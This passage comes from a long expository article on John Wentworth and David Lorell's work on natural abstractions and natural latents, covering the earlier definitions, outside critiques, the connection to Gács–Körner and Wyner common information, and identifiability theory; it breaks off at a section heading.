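Readers disagreed about how much the theorem achieves. One called the mathematics "pretty tautological", since the conserved quantity in the proof is just the distribution of M0 given the shell. They also noted that the proof covers only chains in which the loss reaches exactly zero, but in reality it may only approach zero, as it does with the noisy digit. A later reviewer called it a great theorem that pointed to a wider research direction. The theorem does not show how to find conserved quantities simpler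 than a whole distribution. The summary also depends on which series of shells one draws, so a single system can have many summaries.

### What a short summary implies about a distribution

In the same period Wentworth worked on how to represent abstractions compactly. He started from a classical theorem about sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep everything the data reveal about an unknown parameter. To estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution, for example, a statistician needs only the mean and variance of the sample, two numbers however large the sample grows. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois (KPD) theorem is that, for independent draws from one distribution, a summary of fixed size exists only if the distribution belongs to an *exponential family*:

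P[X1, …, Xn | Θ] = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(f(Θ) · Σ g(Xi)) · Π h(Xi)

In this form the data affect the estimate of Θ only through the sum Σ g(Xi), which has the same number of components for any n. For the normal distribution, g(x) is the pair (x, x²). As *KPD is a weak obstruction* explains, the theorem requires that the range of possible values not depend on the parameter. Without this condition the theorem fails for draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and Θ, where the largest draw is a sufficient summary but the distribution isn't an exponential family.

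*Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (Wentworth, 2021) extends the theorem to variables that influence one another, provided that each interacts directly with only a few others. If a summary of D numbers is sufficient, nearly all the variables must fit the exponential form. When each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket, fewer than k²D variables can be exceptions. In a circuit of simple logic gates, k is 6, so a sufficient summary of ten numbers allows fewer than 360 exceptions among a million variables.

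A reader objected that "dimension" means little here, because some functions pack a whole list of numbers into one number without losing anything. The theorem therefore needs some restriction on the summary, and its proof works only for smooth functions because it takes derivatives. Approximation is a larger problem. *Sufficient statistic paradox* (2020) describes the statistician Persi Diaconis's puzzle about the classical theorem, which seems to make useful summaries impossible unless nature follows very special laws. One of Diaconis's answers is that the theorem doesn't apply to summaries that keep approximately all the information. Wentworth expected his proofs to extend to approximate summaries but didn't work out error bounds.

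The generalized theorem never became a definition of abstraction, because it assumes that a short summary exists. Wentworth hoped to combine it with the Telephone Theorem, which might show when long-range correlations are low-dimensional. In December 2023, Wentworth and Lorell still had only a conjecture connecting natural latents to the exponential form. The standard proof method requires every combination of values to have nonzero probability, but an exact natural latent usually makes some combinations impossible. If Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) and Λ can take more than one value, combinations in which f1(X1) and f2(X2) differ have zero probability.

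### Redundant information and resampling

In February 2022, *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (Wentworth, 2022) proposed a definition that would give one summary for a whole system. It defines abstract information as information that appears in many places, so that it can still be recovered if any one of them is lost. For example, one can estimate a gear's rotation speed from any small patch of its metal.

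Gibbs sampling gives a precise definition of redundant information. The procedure discards the value of one variable in a set, draws a new value from its distribution given all the others, and repeats this with other variables many times. The redundant information is whatever information about the original values remains in the final ones. If the variables are a coin flip and an accurate written record of it, each determines the other, so the result of the flip is never lost. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, only about 0.01 bits of the original information remain after ten redraws.

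Wentworth sketched a proof that distant variables are independent given the quantities conserved by resampling. The same conserved quantities work for every series of nested shells, which removes the Telephone Theorem's dependence on the direction of travel. He concluded that abstractability, the claim that most physical systems have low-dimensional summaries at a distance, was "basically proven" if the argument held up and its loopholes were not critical. However, he wrote that he had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary, so the argument could show at most that a summary exists, not that it is low-dimensional.

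The definition also depends on the order in which two limits are taken. With finitely many variables and no impossible combinations, resampling eventually erases all information about the starting values. In one of Wentworth's examples, resampling alternates between the estimated length of a stick and n noisy measurements of it, each with error σ. Over T rounds, the estimate drifts by roughly σ√(T/n). With a million measurements, it drifts by about 0.01σ in a hundred rounds and 10σ in a hundred million. So the length counts as abstract information only if the number of measurements goes to infinity before the number of rounds does. Wentworth left this problem for a mathematician to resolve. A critical summary in the comments added that he had not shown that a low-dimensional summary exists in any realistic setting.

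Another reader doubted that the useful parts of a model always have locations. "It is nighttime" and "illegal" help to predict many things, but neither has a location. Wentworth's theorem about distant variables is of little use for such concepts, although the resampling definition can still apply to them.

### From minimal latents to natural latents

In December 2022 Wentworth approached the problem from the agent's point of view. An agent who sees many trees can explain their similarities with a latent, the general concept of a tree. Given this latent, the individual trees are independent. Many other latents also make the trees independent, including a complete list of facts about every tree, so Wentworth looked for a minimal latent, one whose information about the trees is contained in every other latent that makes them independent.

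Wentworth no longer had to assume redundancy, because it followed from minimality by the argument he and Lorell later used for the "only if" half of Theorem 2. He described the mathematics as essentially a repackaging of his earlier *A Correspondence Theorem*, which addresses when parts of one model must have counterparts in any other model that predicts equally well. He had also once dismissed that result as a dead end.

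Minimal latents often don't exist. For example, two bits that agree 99% of the time have no exact minimal latent. All four combinations are possible, so the bits have no perfectly redundant information, yet they are far from independent. Similarly, two trees of the same species resemble each other in ways that the general concept of a tree doesn't explain. Wentworth responded by weakening the independence condition. In an infinite collection, any finite group had to be approximately independent, given the latent, of all but finitely many of the others. This allowed for resemblances within a species, but the definition again required an infinite collection.

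In May 2023, Wentworth tried to remove infinity from the definition with the Lightcone Theorem, which covers a resampling process run for a finite number of steps, T. Because influence spreads by at most one link per step, groups of variables more than 2T links apart in the final state are exactly independent given the initial state. But the initial state is as large as the system itself, and he had only tentative ideas for compressing it into a useful summary.

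That December, Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents, whose definition requires neither infinity nor distance. They described the handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing. Alice's hidden digit, for example, qualifies as an approximate natural latent. But two flips of a coin of unknown bias have no good approximate natural latent, because a single flip reveals too little about the bias.

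Later revisions kept the two conditions but replaced stochastic latents with deterministic ones, first in the July 2024 post and then in the paper. The change shows in the paper's abstracts. In March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell asked when one agent's latents can be "faithfully expressed in terms of" another's, and in September they asked when one agent's latents are "a function of" the other's. The failed attempt to derive deterministic latents from stochastic ones came between the two versions.

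### Convergence or repeated restarts

| Definition | Depends on distance | Needs an infinite limit | Allows error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information at a distance (2020) | Yes | No | No |
| Telephone Theorem (2021) | Yes | Yes | Only if it vanishes in the limit |
| Resampling (February 2022) | Only in its main theorem | Yes | Only if it vanishes in the limit |
| Minimal latents (December 2022) | No | In the weakened version | In the weakened version |
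| Natural latents (since December 2023) | No | No | Yes |

This history can be read as steady convergence, though the formulations were not discovered independently. Every stage includes a summary that makes other things independent, which became the mediation condition. Conserved quantities became redundancy, because a quantity that neighbouring shells share exactly can be computed from either shell. Wentworth took the agreement between approaches as support for them, writing in 2022 that when different intuitive formulations turn out to be basically equivalent, this is strong evidence of being on the right track. By his own account, however, he noticed that the Telephone Theorem required redundancy, then worked out resampling, and afterwards arrived at the intuition that abstractions are redundant information. He also had no complete proof that the approaches were equivalent, and expected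 equivalence mainly for infinite systems with local interactions.

The record can also be read less favourably. In 2021 Wentworth hoped for a quick cycle of experiment and theory, but chaos prevented it. In February 2022 he thought the hard part was over and experiments were close. Fifteen months later he was looking for a new foundation because the existing one worked only in infinite limits. Reviewers in 2023 complained of slow progress and overselling.

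The mathematical conditions converged, but the question changed. The early definitions were about what physical systems preserve over long distances, while natural latents are about which concepts translate between agents. Dropping distance made the theorems about translation more general, but it left the abstractability of physical systems unproved, because a latent can satisfy the definition without being small. For example, if two computers hold identical copies of a file of a billion random bits, the natural latent is the entire file.

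## The case for natural latents as a foundation

A natural latent can be as large and meaningless as a file of random bits, so the definition alone gives no reason to expect that minds use natural latents or that human concepts are among them. Wentworth and Lorell give further arguments for both claims, partly in the 2025 paper and partly in forum posts. They don't present these arguments as proofs, and they call the natural latent conditions a first step.

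### From the theorems to shared concepts

Put together, their argument has eight steps:

1. Two minds assign the same probabilities to two parts of the world, X1 and X2. (Assumed.)
2. They draw the line between X1 and X2 in the same place. (Assumed.)
3. Each mind has latents that fully explain the dependence between X1 and X2. (Assumed.)
4. X1 and X2 have a natural latent. (Argued informally, from examples.)
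5. Each mind's latents determine that natural latent. (Proved, given steps 1 to 4.)
6. A mind with limited memory or unreliable inputs will represent the natural latent as a variable in its own right. (Argued informally.)
7. The two minds therefore have equivalent variables. (Proved, given step 6.)
8. Everyday concepts, such as trees and cars, are natural latents or are built from them. (Argued informally.)

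Step 2 may be fairly harmless in physical systems. Wentworth and Lorell expect that many ways of cutting a gas into well-separated chunks will give nearly the same latent. Step 4 is a larger commitment, because they accept that many sets of observables have no natural latent.

Step 5 is weaker than it looks, because a system can hold information about something without having a concept of it. A memory card full of photographs contains enough information to determine the colour of every bike in them, but nobody would say the card has a concept of colour. Step 6 has to show why holding the information would lead to having a separate variable for it. It rests on two arguments, one about memory and one about unreliable inputs, and the paper introduces both as things we should "intuitively expect".

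### Limited memory favours the smallest mediator

Suppose Alice draws random green and purple lines, copies only the green ones, and sends the copy to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. Carol sees Alice's picture and must later predict things about Bob's. The green lines are a natural latent because they appear in full in both pictures and the pictures are otherwise unrelated. Any summary of Alice's picture that keeps everything relevant to Bob's must contain them. Wentworth and Lorell argue that if Carol's memory is limited, she will remember the green lines and forget the rest.

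This works only if Carol doesn't know what she will be asked. If the only question were whether Bob's picture has a green line in the top left corner, one bit would be enough. Wentworth and Lorell reply that the world is complicated and real agents rarely know in advance what they will need to predict. They say an earlier result, the Gooder Regulator Theorem, could make this reply rigorous.

Part of the argument already follows from Theorem 1. Let X1 and X2 be the two pictures, Λ the natural latent, and T whatever Carol keeps from X1. If T keeps everything X1 reveals about X2, then T is a mediator, so it determines Λ. The joint entropy of T and Λ can be expanded in two ways:

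H(T) + H(Λ|T) = H(Λ) + H(T|Λ)

In the exact case, H(Λ|T) is zero, so T has the least entropy when H(T|Λ) is also zero, which makes T the same variable as Λ under another label. In the approximate case, if T has at most δ bits more entropy than Λ, then H(T|Λ) is at most δ + H(Λ|T), and Theorem 1 bounds H(Λ|T).

A theorem about learning is still missing. It would have to show that a realistic learner with limited memory ends up close to this smallest summary, and cover the case where even that summary doesn't fit in memory. A reviewer of Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 post, who called it a classic, hoped for a result of this kind. For some design of bounded agent, given enough computing power and observations of a complicated but well-understood environment, the theorem would predict which parts of the environment appear in the agent's model and how accurately. It would also predict which parts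 of the model stay the same as more data arrive. The reviewer said it was still an open question which properties of environments and agents lead to many natural latents.

Wentworth and Lorell admit that the memory argument fails for one of their examples. The general properties of dogs include the typical dog genome, which they put at about 1.2 gigabytes. Nobody remembers it or could work it out by looking at dogs. Yet people seem to model dogs as independent of one another given general properties that they mostly don't know. Wentworth and Lorell call it an open research question why this should be useful.

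### Unreliable inputs favour the largest redund

A system that can't rely on any single input has reason to track facts it could recover from its other inputs. Those facts are redunds, and the largest redund is the natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell apply the same idea to language. People learn a word such as "dog" from a handful of examples, so they must already have found the candidate meanings from their own experience. No two people have seen the same dogs, so a word's meaning has to be something that each speaker can recover from a different sample. One dog is too small a sample, since it might have three legs, so Wentworth and Lorell use random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs. If the word should also be as informative as possible, it must refer to the natural latent.

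Here too the theorems cover the final step, since any redund as informative as the natural latent is equivalent to it. The missing theorem would show that training with unreliable inputs produces a separate variable for the largest redund. This isn't obvious, because a robot with two cameras can use details that only one of them sees and fall back on the shared information when that camera fails. It must be able to compute the shared information, but it has no reason to discard the rest. For language, a theorem would also have to explain why speakers want the most informative word, since people often say that something is "hot" when they could give its temperature.

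The argument also looks circular, because it defines the concept of a dog by what one can learn from a set of dogs. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to clustering algorithms, which start with a guess about which items belong together, estimate each group's properties, regroup the items by those properties, and repeat. These algorithms usually settle on one of a few solutions. A reader objected that someone must still choose which properties to compare, and that looking at fur, barks and genomes already draws on the concept of a dog. The reply was that this is indeed a separate problem, but that the choice should make little difference, since sorting animals by genome or by appearance gives the same group of dogs.

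### Choosing what words refer to

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* describes the most detailed of the proposed uses. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealized learner that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. In the post, two of them meet as customer and bartender. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. If the bartender classifies drinks by alcohol content and the customer by colour, the customer may expect something blue and get something pink. They can't exchange enough examples to learn each other's categories, so they need a Schelling point, a choice each can reach independently because it stands out.

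The post replaces probabilities with program lengths. Each drink is a string of data, and a latent Λ is another string. Mediation means that Λ, together with a separate string of details for each drink, is close to the shortest description of all the drinks. Redundancy means that Λ and one drink's details are close to the shortest description of that drink alone. If two latents each meet both conditions, a short program can compute either from the other.

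The customer and the bartender each try to sort the drinks into groups so that every group has its own natural latent and the groups have nothing in common. If such a sorting exists, it is unique, so they arrive at nearly the same categories. The bartender can then make a new drink by combining the latent of the right category with fresh random details.

The post calls the assumption that both already divide the world into the same individual drinks its "most egregious simplification". The natural latents also aren't guaranteed to exist. Real drinks of different kinds have things in common, such as being liquids in containers, and the post treats such facts as background knowledge that both share. It suggests they share this knowledge because it is probably organized by natural latents too, but that is a guess.

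A reviewer wrote that the result made natural latents look more like a useful idea and less like a by-product of working with Bayesian networks. The reviewer also asked for rigorous examples and tentatively suggested one: feeding independent random strings into a complicated program and treating the program as the latent of its outputs. This example needs a further condition, because if a long program always prints 0, its outputs don't reflect its complexity. The reviewer added that people's categories depend partly on what they care about, which the post's formalism can't express.

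### Concepts that survive a change of theory

The concept of temperature survived when physicists stopped treating heat as a fluid and began treating it as molecular motion. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could check in advance whether a concept is likely to last like this. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory has latents that explain all the dependence between those parts, then any natural latent of the old theory is a function of the new theory's latents. Scientists can check the two conditions for a natural latent, mediation and redundancy, without knowing what the new theory will be.

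The theorem requires the two theories to agree exactly about the observables, but new theories usually change some predictions. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* acknowledges that arguably small differences in prediction can make the theorems fail badly, but answers that the two agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment. A reply in the post's comments recommends the version based on program lengths, in which a difference between the agents' starting assumptions only adds to the error. Under either answer, a scientist today still cannot know which observations a future theory will predict the same way, though well-tested ones are the obvious choice.

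The paper also raises the question of how psychologists might justify factor models, which explain scores on many tests by a few hidden traits, but doesn't return to it in the conclusion. The redundancy condition would be hard to meet here, since each test, or each group of tests, would have to determine the trait nearly on its own.

### Translating between people and AI systems

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* proposes a use in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Suppose Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while a network learns to predict them equally well by an opaque method. If a researcher finds activations in the network that mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, those activations must approximately encode the bias. If the researcher can also estimate the activations from either set of 100 alone, they are approximately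 equivalent to the bias. The researcher can therefore use Alice's model to learn what those activations represent.

The post presents this as a possible way to address what it calls the pointers problem. Human goals refer to things like friends and trees, so an AI system needs matching concepts to pursue those goals. The 2023 version of *The Plan*, a regularly updated account of the research strategy, puts translation near the end. Researchers would first work out a theory of agency and abstraction good enough to support reliable interpretability, then look through an AI system's concepts for a suitable goal and redirect the system towards it.

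Readers have pointed out several obstacles. An AI system may learn from data that people can't use. The reply was that the theorems require agreement only about some part of the world, so the system may know more about the rest. People also care about many things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining, so redundancy fails for those things. And if "good" is a natural concept, "seems good but is bad" may be one too, so someone would still have to tell the two apart inside the system.

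Another reader argued that real agents have vast numbers of latents, most of them irrelevant, and that natural latents don't pick out the ones that matter. The suggested answer was that latents spread over more of the world are more likely to matter, so the common features of cats usually matter more than one cat's genome. The reader replied that the features cats share are not what matters most about them. Another objection, in the discussion of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, was that two agents hardly ever learn from the same data. The response was that the model was indeed "definitely toy/oversimplified" in this respect.

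None of this work is ready to use. When asked about applications to AI safety, Wentworth said that anyone trying to apply it directly to large language models is probably deeply confused. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, everyday concepts will probably need more complicated structures, built from several latents. The 2025 update of *The Plan* describes getting feedback on the theory by checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems.

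### How confident Wentworth is

The probabilities Wentworth has given are for the natural abstraction hypothesis, not the theorems. In a forum comment that predates the work on natural latents, he explained that his earlier estimate of about 70% was the joint probability that the hypothesis is true and that the things human values refer to are natural abstractions. He had since raised that estimate to at least 85%.

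He was less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ widely between cultures. Two people can mean the same thing by "liberty" and disagree about how much it matters. An AI system could then share their concept of liberty, but there would be no single human view of its importance for the system to learn.

He also expected people to be able to learn most of the unfamiliar concepts an AI system might use, much as someone from a snowless country soon recognizes snow as a kind of thing. He made an exception for systems with so much computing power that their concepts would not fit in a human brain.

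Much of Wentworth's outlook on AI depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he compares his views with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about advanced AI. Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis and expects AI systems to have concepts fundamentally alien to people, at least where it matters most. Wentworth writes that if he rejected it too, his views would look basically like Yudkowsky's.

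## The objection that the results are old or thin

Critics of Wentworth's work on abstraction have objected that the theorems prove less than he claims and that information theorists had already proved the main result. Two outside reviews from 2023 make the first objection most fully, one by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the other by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner. Both appeared months before the first post on natural latents, so they criticize the earlier definitions. The later theorems resolve some of their complaints but not others.

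### Soares: suggestive mathematics

Soares had himself hoped for a theory of this kind, and he used a box of gas to explain why. Someone with near-perfect knowledge of the starting state and enough computing power could predict a single particle's velocity after a long time by simulating every collision. Anyone with less can do no better than a standard statistical distribution that depends only on the energy. So even a superhuman predictor has to use energy or something equivalent, unless it can simulate the whole box. Soares wanted to know whether concepts such as "tree" and "window" have a weaker form of this property.

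Soares questioned Wentworth at length and concluded that the theorems didn't help. The resampling theorem requires infinitely many variables, but a real category such as windows has only finitely many members. Soares constructed an example in which the information left in the infinite case is not the limit of what is left in larger and larger finite cases. The theorem can therefore work at infinity and break down for finite systems, which is the reverse of the problem with many equations physicists use.

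Soares also thought that the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes what most needs explaining, that a short summary exists. Wentworth had been treating a small latent as if it guaranteed a short summary, but it doesn't. For example, the centre of a Cauchy distribution is a single number, but the shortest summary that keeps everything the measurements reveal about it is the full sorted list of measurements. Soares wanted to know when and why short summaries exist. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems".

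Soares credited Wentworth with good intuitions and expected a repaired theorem to be worth having. His main complaint was that Wentworth made claims in English that the mathematics suggested but did not prove. He asked Wentworth to be more careful, because readers will build on a claim if they think a theorem supports it. He guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would allow a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which of them it used.

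### Chan, Lang and Jenner: claims without theorems

Chan, Lang and Jenner broke the programme into separate claims, checked which theorem, if any, supported each, and found that the support came mostly from intuition and examples. Their appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, includes a case study of the Telephone Theorem, which Wentworth had cited as showing that distant parts of a system interact through a low-dimensional summary. The theorem doesn't imply this, since it also holds for a chain that passes on all its information, however much there is.

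They also objected that information theory doesn't account for how hard something is to compute. A one-way permutation f is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. X and f(X) carry the same information, but f(X) is useless to someone who needs X. If two minds had concepts related in this way, an information-theoretic theorem would imply that the concepts were equivalent, even though neither mind's designers could translate in both directions.

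The reviewers also objected that infinite limits are the wrong place to look for everyday abstractions. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out its effects long before they could matter in another galaxy. They added that the arguments about resampling and minimal latents were only sketches, and that the definitions depend on how one divides a system into variables.

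Finally, there had been almost no testing, although testing was the project's original purpose. In unpublished attempts described in the appendix, Wentworth and a colleague failed to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, while a related experiment on an image-generating network worked well. The reviewers proposed a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One would search for the smallest latent that makes the pixels of an image independent, then check whether it records the digit and the handwriting style. They warned that the proposal had serious problems, including that the latent might contain the right information in an unreadable form.

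Wentworth agreed with the criticisms about representation and infinite limits, and said he had been working on both. He also withdrew his claim to have basically proved that low-dimensional summaries exist, writing that he had been "a bit overexcited". He disagreed about the choice of variables, arguing that physics is local, so nobody would naturally describe the world with variables that mix five distant patches of space. A reviewer answered that physicists routinely describe a collection of particles by its centre of mass, which mixes all of them.

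On precision, Wentworth argued that researchers should formalize an idea only once they have found the right formalism, and that universities reward work that is easy to defend over work that finds the truth quickly. He ran experiments when he expected to learn from them and did not try to produce proof he could defend to others. This is a reasonable way to explore, but it gives outsiders little reason to share his confidence. He later conceded that the finite case was harder than he had expected when he wrote most of the posts under review.

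### Which complaints the later theorems answer

The objection about infinity no longer applies, because Theorem 1 covers two windows as well as a million and has an explicit error bound. The proofs are complete and short enough to check by hand. In the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell separate what they have proved from what they only expect.

Soares's question about short summaries is still open, because the theorems don't explain why the world should contain natural latents or why those latents should be small.

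Another remaining problem is that translating between latents can take too much computation. Suppose X1 and X2 both contain the same 300-digit number K and are otherwise unrelated. Alice's latent is K and Bob's is f(K), where f is a one-way permutation. Both are exact natural latents, so each determines the other and H(K|f(K)) is zero. But in practice nobody could compute K from f(K), so Bob would have to go back to the observables to find it. To guarantee usable translation, a theorem would have to limit computation as well as entropy.

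The choice of variables is now an explicit assumption, but it matters as much as before. The reviewers' example was a pair of particles always on the same side of some point. To make this precise, suppose that both particles are near +3 or both are near −3, with equal probability, and that each position has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. If the observables are the two positions, the side is a good natural latent. It mediates exactly, and the sign of either position gives the wrong side only about once in 740 cases. If the observables are instead the centre of mass and the displacement of one particle from the other, they are exactly independent, and the only natural latent is a constant. Both descriptions contain the same information, and physicists use both.

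The paper reports no experiments. Its only numerical result is the calculation about the median of a thousand coin flips.

### What two variables have in common

The charge that the results are old is easier to settle. Information theorists have two standard measures of what a pair of variables share, and both are closely related to natural latents.

We can discard irrelevant detail in X1 by grouping values that lead to the same predictions about X2, that is, values x1 and x1′ for which P[X2|x1] = P[X2|x1′]. The group's label, T1, is the *minimal sufficient statistic* of X1 for X2. It is sufficient because it keeps everything X1 reveals about X2, and minimal because every other sufficient statistic determines it. T2 is the minimal sufficient statistic of X2 for X1. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that both measures of common information stay the same when X1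 and X2 are replaced by sufficient statistics.

Péter Gács and János Körner introduced the earlier measure in 1973. *Gács–Körner common information* is the most that both variables determine:

K = max H(f1(X1)), over functions with f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1.

In the terms of the theorems, it is the entropy of the largest exact redund. One can find this redund by writing the values of X1 in one column and the values of X2 in another, then drawing a line between any two that can occur together. The resulting diagram has one or more connected pieces. Either variable determines which piece the pair is in, and any other exact redund is a function of that piece. The piece, written W, is called the *common part* of the two variables.

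Aaron Wyner's measure, from 1975, is the least information that makes the variables independent:

C = min I(Λ; X1, X2), over latents Λ with I(X1; X2 | Λ) = 0.

This minimum is over all exact mediators. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) illustrates common information with two sets of pictures, one of airplanes and one of unicorns, all against a blue sky. The common information should be the number of bits needed to describe the sky. If the airplane and the unicorn are independent given the sky, and each picture shows the sky completely, both measures equal that number and the sky is an exact natural latent.

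In general the two measures differ, with the mutual information between them:

K ≤ I(X1; X2) ≤ C.

The mutual information between the variables is an upper bound on the information in their common part and a lower bound on the information in a mediator. Gács and Körner's paper is titled *Common information is far less than mutual information*.

### The exact case was known by 1974

An exact natural latent over two observables exists precisely when K, C and the mutual information are all equal. The proof uses an identity that holds for any latent and follows from the chain rule:

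I(Λ; X1, X2) = I(X1; X2) − I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1).

The last three terms are the mediation error and the two redundancy errors of a stochastic natural latent. For an exact mediator, the mediation error is zero, so the information it contains exceeds the mutual information by the sum of its redundancy errors. If C equals the mutual information, both redundancy errors of the best mediator are zero, and it is an exact stochastic natural latent.

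A deterministic natural latent must then exist too. If x1 and x2 can occur together, the redundancy conditions give

P[Λ | x1] = P[Λ | x1, x2] = P[Λ | x2].

Following the lines of the diagram from value to value, one finds the same distribution for Λ throughout each connected piece. The observables therefore tell us about Λ only through the common part W, so I(Λ; X1, X2) is at most H(W). By the identity, I(Λ; X1, X2) equals the mutual information, and H(W) can't exceed the mutual information either, so the two are equal. Finally, because each observable determines W,

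I(X1; X2) = H(W) + I(X1; X2 | W).

The last term must be zero, so W mediates and is a deterministic natural latent. Conversely, any exact natural latent satisfies the identity with all three errors at zero. Then C equals the mutual information and, by the same argument, so does K.

Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014), in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, state this equivalence and credit it to Rudolf Ahlswede and János Körner's 1974 conference paper, *On common information and related characteristics of correlated information sources*, which later papers, such as *A short proof of the Gács–Körner theorem* (2023), cite in a 2006 printing. Wang and colleagues' equivalent conditions include that some latent meets all three stochastic conditions exactly and that the common part mediates. So the exact version of the claim that a stochastic natural latent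 implies a deterministic one is about fifty years older than Wentworth and Lorell's attempt to prove an approximate version.

Wang and colleagues needed the result for cryptography. Two people, also called Alice and Bob, want to produce random outputs with a given joint distribution, and neither may learn more about the other's output than their own output reveals. If an exact natural latent exists, they can do this by conversation alone. Alice draws a value for the latent and announces it, and each then privately draws their own output given that value. If none exists, they need more than conversation, such as a suitable noisy channel. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) uses the same equality between common and mutual information to study how much private data a release must reveal.

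The 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell rederives one of these conditions, that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given a quantity that each of them determines. None of its five references is about common information. Readers on LessWrong made the connection to that literature. *two classical answers to what do two variables share* equates zero mediation error with Wyner's constraint and shows that a latent with zero redundancy errors can carry at most K bits about the observables.

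### Two nearly equal bits

A sequel, *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, reports that one percent of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. For example, none exists when the two copies of Alice's hidden digit disagree with probability p = 0.01.

All four combinations can occur, so the diagram has a single connected piece and K is 0. If the copies never disagreed, K would be 1 bit, and the slightest chance of disagreement reduces it to nothing. Write h(p) for the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability p. The mutual information is 1 − h(p), or about 0.92 bits. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) gives Wyner's formula for his own measure in this case:

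C = 1 + h(p) − 2h((1 − √(1 − 2p))/2).

For p = 0.01 this is about 0.99 bits. Alice's hidden digit is a mediator that achieves this minimum.

X1 can serve as the latent. It mediates exactly and X1 determines it, so the only error is the uncertainty that remains about it given X2, which is H(X1|X2) = h(0.01), or about 0.08 bits. By Theorem 1, every exact mediator leaves at most 0.08 bits of X1 undetermined. Two agents can therefore translate this latent almost perfectly, even though the bits have zero Gács-Körner common information.

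With p = 0.11 the picture is much worse, as the table shows (all figures are in bits).

| | Bits disagree 1% of the time | Bits disagree 11% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gács–Körner common information | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Wyner common information | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Least total redundancy error of an exact mediator | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Error with X1 as the latent | 0.08 | 0.50 |
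| Error with a constant as the latent | 0.92 | 0.50 |

A constant carries no information, so it has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the full mutual information between the bits. When the bits disagree 1% of the time, X1 is a far better latent than a constant. When they disagree 11% of the time, the two latents have the same error. The bits still agree 89% of the time, but treating one of them as a concept they share is then no more accurate than treating them as having nothing in common.

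The fourth row of the table is the difference between Wyner's measure and the mutual information, as the identity requires. Some of the approximate theory is also old. Wang and colleagues credit a 2011 paper by two of them with the theorem that this difference is at most δ if and only if some exact mediator has total redundancy errors of at most δ. They add that Wyner's measure changes continuously with the probabilities, whereas Gács and Körner's jumps.

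### Identifiability theory

Machine learning researchers have also proved theorems about when latents are unique. A model is *identifiable* if the distribution of the observables determines its latents, apart from harmless changes such as relabelling. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (ICML 2025) studies data that fall into several classes. If the classes differ enough, comparing them recovers the hidden concepts, with no assumptions about the type of concept or the equations that connect the concepts to the data. If the classes differ enough in only some respects, the theory still guarantees recovery of some concepts. The paper tests its results on synthetic and real data. The work on natural latents does not yet have comparable tests.

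These theorems answer a different question. Suppose three clerks copy a hidden digit, each with independent errors, and every learner assumes that the copies come from one hidden binary digit. As long as each copy is somewhat informative, the probabilities of the eight possible triples determine every clerk's error rates, up to the choice of which value to call 0. If each clerk is wrong 30% of the time, the learners still agree completely about what the latent is, but they can't be sure of its value in a given case. A majority vote of the three copies would be wrong 22% of the time, and a single copy leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the digit.

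A natural latent requires that observers be able to tell its value, which is a stricter condition on the world, but the guarantee needs fewer assumptions about the other agent. Bob's latent only has to explain the dependence between the observables. He needn't assume that the hidden variable is binary, or even that a true hidden variable exists. Identifiability is therefore suited to learners with the same kind of model, but alignment researchers worry about the case where nobody knows what kind of model the other mind has, which is the case natural latents suit.

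### What remains new

Ahlswede and Körner's equivalence and the 2011 theorem are about whether a good latent exists for a single distribution. Theorem 1 compares two latents that may belong to different agents, and bounds the uncertainty about one given the other when both meet their conditions only approximately. Theorem 2 adds the converse, that translation is not guaranteed for any other mediator. The application to agents with different concepts is also new, and it is the reason to require both mediation and redundancy.

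The mathematics is not difficult. For example, *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* reproves Theorem 1 as an exercise, using ordinary entropy algebra. An information theorist in the 1970s could have proved both theorems quickly, but would have needed a reason to ask about translation.

The objection that the results are thin therefore applies more to the programme's wider claims than to the theorems. The omission of the older literature matters in practice because that literature has formulas that show how good a natural latent can be. For two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ > 0, for example, C exceeds the mutual information by log₂(1 + ρ) bits. At a correlation of 0.99, the variables have about 2.8 bits of mutual information, and the redundancy errors of any exact mediator total at least about 0.99 bits. As the correlation approaches 1, the mutual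 information grows without limit, but this minimum error still rises, towards 1 bit.

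## The objection that abstractions depend on the observer

Other critics attack the hypothesis that the mathematics was meant to support, not the mathematics itself. Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) that when two systems use the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because they are similar, not because of a fact about the world. On this view, people share the concept of a tree because they have similar eyes, surroundings, brains and uses for trees.

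### Cameras, pixels and honeybees

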